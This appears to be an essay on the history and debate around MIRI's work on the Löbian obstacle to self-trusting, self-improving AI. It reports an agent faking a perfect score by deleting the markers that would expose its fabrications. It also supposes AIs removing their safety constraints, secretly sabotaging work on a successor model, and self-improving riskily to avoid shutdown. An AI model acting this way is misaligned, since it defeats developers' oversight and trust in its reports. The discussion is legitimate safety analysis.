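MIRI's researchers did not expect Löb's theorem to stop anyone from building a self-improving AI, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said in their 2013 paper. They presented the obstacle as a sharply defined puzzle that people could start on immediately, as a step toward a theory of self-modifying agents. Most of the later argument has been about whether solving the puzzle would help make real AI systems safe.

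### Why study a problem that real AI may never meet?

Fallenstein told Steinhardt that she expected a safe self-improving AI to rely on something like formal proofs, so it would need a way around the obstacle.

By 2016 Soares was defending the work differently. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) wrote that advanced AI systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based" and that MIRI had no intention of building them out of theorem provers. MIRI used logic because it already had good tools for stating claims like "this program outputs 7". Nobody had a satisfactory theory of how a reasoner with limited time should handle such claims, especially claims about its own code, and Soares saw the obstacle as a symptom of that gap. His method was to imagine designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and look for what he still wouldn't know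 how to do.

In an email that Soares published with comments, Yudkowsky predicted that the techniques people eventually use will have very simple cores, and that the complicated parts of current results will not carry over to real AIs. He thought the main benefit of the work was stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open, so that future researchers don't run into them unaware.

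Fallenstein's answer looks weaker now than it did in 2013, since AI companies have made some progress towards self-improving systems without using proofs. Soares's answer is harder to test. It would gain support if work on the puzzle led to better theories of reasoning. MIRI later produced one such theory, logical induction, but by Soares's own account it grew out of two papers about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, not out of attempts to repair agents that act on proofs.

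### An artifact of formal logic?

Soares and Fallenstein raised this objection themselves in 2014, granting that their results might look like artifacts of models based on formal logic, since practical agents would have to reason about their successors with uncertainty. They replied that many of the same difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics, citing Fallenstein's work on the procrastination paradox in Christiano's system.

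This reply was good at the time because it showed that replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough. But the difficulty Fallenstein carried over to probabilities was that an agent might trust its successors too much, whereas the Löbian obstacle prevents it from trusting them at all. Christiano's system also gave an agent almost exact knowledge of its own probabilities, which no real reasoner has. Two years later, logical induction provided a computable reasoner that could largely trust its later beliefs.

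In 2016, Soares agreed with a reviewer that principled reasoning with probabilities would probably not run into similar problems, and noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He said MIRI aimed to turn intuitions like this into mathematics.

He maintained that a heuristic, the kind of rough method real AI systems rely on, probably won't work very well if it approximates something that wouldn't work. This is true of chess programs, which would play badly if the complete search they approximate chose bad moves. But a heuristic for trusting successors need not approximate a proof. Suppose the railway scheduler hands control to a new version because the last twenty versions all worked well. This could go badly wrong, for example if the new version is the first one able to hide a fault, but Löb's theorem would not be the cause.

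### Christiano's argument

Christiano, who had worked on tiling agents with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, set out his doubts in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*.

He asks us to suppose that an agent, A, shares our values and can estimate any quantity as well as we can. When A decides whether to build another agent, B, it can estimate how good the world would be with B in it. Because A estimates as well as people do, it won't predictably overrate or underrate B, so it will give B the right weight in its decision. A doesn't need to believe that everything B concludes is true.

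According to Christiano, people trust themselves in much the same way. They have no axiom that their reasoning is sound, but they have seen how often it is right. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgements like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that further facts can overturn. If he learned that he gave a probability of 49% to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability", he would start believing it.

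Christiano also rejected the argument about a million small risks. Once AI does most of the work of designing AI, he expected a few changes to make it so capable that its earlier designs no longer mattered. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply its ability by

1.3^10 ≈ 13.8.

At that rate, even a millionfold improvement takes only 53 changes. For a 99% chance that all 53 go well, each can carry a risk of about one in 5,000, which is far easier to establish than one in a hundred million. The AI would lose little by saving up small changes until they amounted to 30%, because while it waited it would still work at at least 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have reached.

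He also thought the most dangerous errors would be rare. An ordinary bug makes a program work worse, and people notice. Only an unusual bug would change what a program aims at while leaving it working almost exactly as intended. Hackers search for such improbable flaws, but he saw no similar adversary in AI design. The old version could also monitor the new one as it ran. If this still proved difficult, people could leave it to an AI with human-level reasoning, which would judge a system's reliability as well as they do.

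Christiano's arithmetic is more convincing than his view of accidents. A process that searches for high scores can act like an adversary even if nobody intends it to. For example, Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine got its perfect score by removing the markers that would have exposed its fabrications, and its programming still worked.

The larger difficulty is that Christiano assumes an AI that already shares our values. If the AI doesn't share them, leaving the question of successors to it would be dangerous. But a perfect solution to the Löbian obstacle would also be dangerous in that case, because it would help an AI with bad values pass them on intact. This supports Christiano's preference for working on other parts of the safety problem first.

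Kumar took the opposite view when Creighton interviewed him. He argued that the technical problem is largely independent of what "safe" means, because much of it is building an agent that reliably does whatever it is meant to do, even as it becomes more capable. This is true of the formal models, where designers can swap one goal for another. But nobody can yet locate the goals of a neural network, so researchers can't solve reliability first and specify the goal afterwards.

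Christiano thought the puzzle contained something real. When Steinhardt complained in their online discussion that MIRI had oversold Christiano's probabilistic logic, Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its significance. But he pointed out that no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People plainly reason like this, and he thought it would be interesting to know how.

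### The reviews of 2016

Open Philanthropy sought outside opinions in 2016 while deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI put forward five papers and results, of which only one, Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL, was about self-trust. Each of the four written papers had two reviewers from among Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. (Olah and Amodei later helped to found Anthropic.) Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed papers anonymously.

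Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of the HOL paper. The academic reviewer called the results "an important milestone" towards the formal analysis of systems that partly understand themselves, and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. The reviewer praised the logic and the programming but did not address whether advanced AI would need them.

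The two advisers who reviewed the paper both doubted that the obstacle was important. One thought it was probably no problem for an AI that reasons with probabilities and judges its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, and doubted that anyone would understand the reasoning of practical AI systems well enough to apply such a theory. But this adviser added that anyone who considered the matter settled had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's case. The adviser agreed that AI systems will help to build other AI systems and that judging the results will take some tricky reasoning, but didn't think this paper was a productive step towards it.

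The other adviser wrote that "we probably don't live in a world where this particular problem is an issue", because AI agents would mostly use heuristics. If people did build an AI that worked by proving theorems, there would probably be easier ways to avoid the problem. The designers could give it enough layers of trust for any finite number of successors. Or they could divide it into parts and let it improve some of them, as long as each kept a few fairly weak properties.

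A participant in the discussion with Steinhardt illustrated the modular idea with a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box. The box also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module, assumed to be free of bugs, vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The designers then let the arm's planner propose changes to its own code, which the module must also approve. The participant asked whether the module would really reject a faster sorting routine.

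Presumably it would not. It could also approve a much smarter planner if it stayed in place to veto the planner's actions. Replacing the module itself with a smarter one is a harder case, because the old module would have to judge vetoes that it cannot work out in advance. Soares told the adviser that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He also said that MIRI could have picked a large finite number of layers, but that this would treat the symptom and leave the gap in the theory.

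Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its research agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. It likened the total output it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep-learning systems do much of the work of AI development, and the laboratories' safeguards do not obviously draw on research on the obstacle.

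The low opinion of MIRI's output is weaker evidence than the advisers' arguments. MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative", but it had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that prediction was reasonable, the negative reviews are little evidence either way. The selection of papers also favoured newer staff, and Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid work that Christiano had contributed to. Open Philanthropy described its judgement about the agenda's relevance as particularly tentative. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.

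Soares thought his real disagreement with the advisers was about the prospects for AI safety and basic research, not logic. They all expected that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human AI reasons. Soares was more pessimistic about making such an AI safe without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first, though so far it has not.

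### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI never cited the Löbian obstacle in its strategy updates as a reason for giving up a line of research. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) counted early statements of the obstacle among MIRI's contributions, alongside logical induction. He also reported that he had stumbled across a solution to the original tiling problem while working mainly on something else, and in a footnote he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." MIRI had by then decided to keep most new results private by default, so outsiders could not check the solution from the announcement.

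The "something else" was a set of research directions that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its researchers were looking for a way to build powerful AI that people could understand from the start. It would replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to their parameters. Soares thought that an advanced system built on principles like those of current AI would be "too opaque to align in practice", even if researchers made it much more robust. Another reason he gave for the shift was that agent foundations, MIRI's name for its earlier theoretical work, needed an unusual type of mathematician, while good engineers from many backgrounds could help with the new projects.

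MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that this effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares could not tell whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard or whether the underlying theory was wrong. He attributed the loss of hope partly to slow progress, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. MIRI was cutting back the projects from 2017 and continued some of the older work, though some readers mistakenly took the announcement to mean that it had given up on agent foundations.

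Time was also the main consideration in 2024, when MIRI (2024) turned towards policy and public communication because it thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment quickly enough. In its end-of-year report, MIRI (2024) described its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" in 2021 and 2022, and said it was now hiring communications staff and technical governance researchers.

MIRI's updates suggest that the Löbian obstacle was not the main problem MIRI had to solve to build a safe AI. If it had been, Soares's solution should have made MIRI more hopeful, but within two years he and Yudkowsky were looking for a new plan. MIRI's change of course is not evidence that it failed to overcome the obstacle.

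### The case for continuing

Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of nobody else who was still working on tiling. He continued because he wanted to find safety constraints that an AI would choose to keep. If an AI would remove its constraints given the chance, its builders are in effect fighting it, because they must make sure it never gets the chance. This reasoning applies even to an AI that nobody plans to let rewrite itself.

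Demski hopes that the same theory will eventually explain when people are justified in trusting an AI, and when an AI will leave human decisions alone. Researchers might then agree on safety criteria that could come to apply to commercial AI, perhaps through regulation. He admits that this is a long way off. He can imagine researchers completely solving the problem of how an AI with precisely defined values trusts its successors, and still learning little about when people should trust an AI.

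Löb's theorem now plays only a small part in this plan. Demski told a reader of his project description that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thought it better to prove that a whole system has certain safety properties than to prove each of its actions safe separately. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, though he hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with a related result by Payor.

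The reader had asked whether the obstacle was worth the extra difficulty. Suppose the highest level of a learning algorithm stays fixed, while the AI it produces becomes very powerful and can improve itself in more limited ways. Researchers might be able to argue that this AI will turn out well without first solving the problem of unlimited self-modification.

Demski was less hopeful, because training might produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement. The reader answered that a good enough guarantee about the whole system would also limit its parts, but doubted that people could work out how to train such a system within two decades. A fixed top level would remove the need for an AI to prove its own reasoning sound, but people would still have to find out what goals the lower levels had learned.

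### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that an AI might turn down successors out of fear, a more ordinary reason than Löb's theorem. People have good reasons to worry about building an AI more capable than they are, and Salib argues that an AI has similar reasons to worry about a more capable version of itself. If nobody knows how to control what a smarter system wants, the AI doesn't know either, and its replacement might not share its goals. The usual account of self-improvement, as Salib summarises it, instead assumes that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

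An AI that can improve itself but doesn't recognise the danger to its goals may go ahead and accidentally lose them. One that recognises the danger but can't control its successor's goals has a reason to hold back. One that can control them lacks that reason and may go ahead. Salib thinks AIs able to improve themselves will probably recognise the danger and hold back, but he accepts that the other cases are possible. On a Lawfare podcast, he concluded that if AIs can recognise the risk before they can improve themselves, the danger of runaway self-improvement is "somewhat lower" than the standard story suggests.

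Readers of the argument found several gaps. Learning to pass on its own goals would make an AI safe from its successors, but it would protect people only if those goals were good for them. An AI could also improve itself without putting a new agent in charge, by building a better model of the world or running more copies of itself, and neither seems as frightening as a replacement. An AI that expects rivals to overtake it, or people to shut it down, might accept a risky improvement because not improving looks worse.

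In today's laboratories, people decide to build the next model, and the current one does part of the work. A model that distrusted its successor could refuse to help, which its developers would probably notice. But it would also have a reason to do the work badly and hide it, which is harder to detect and might make the next model less safe for everyone.
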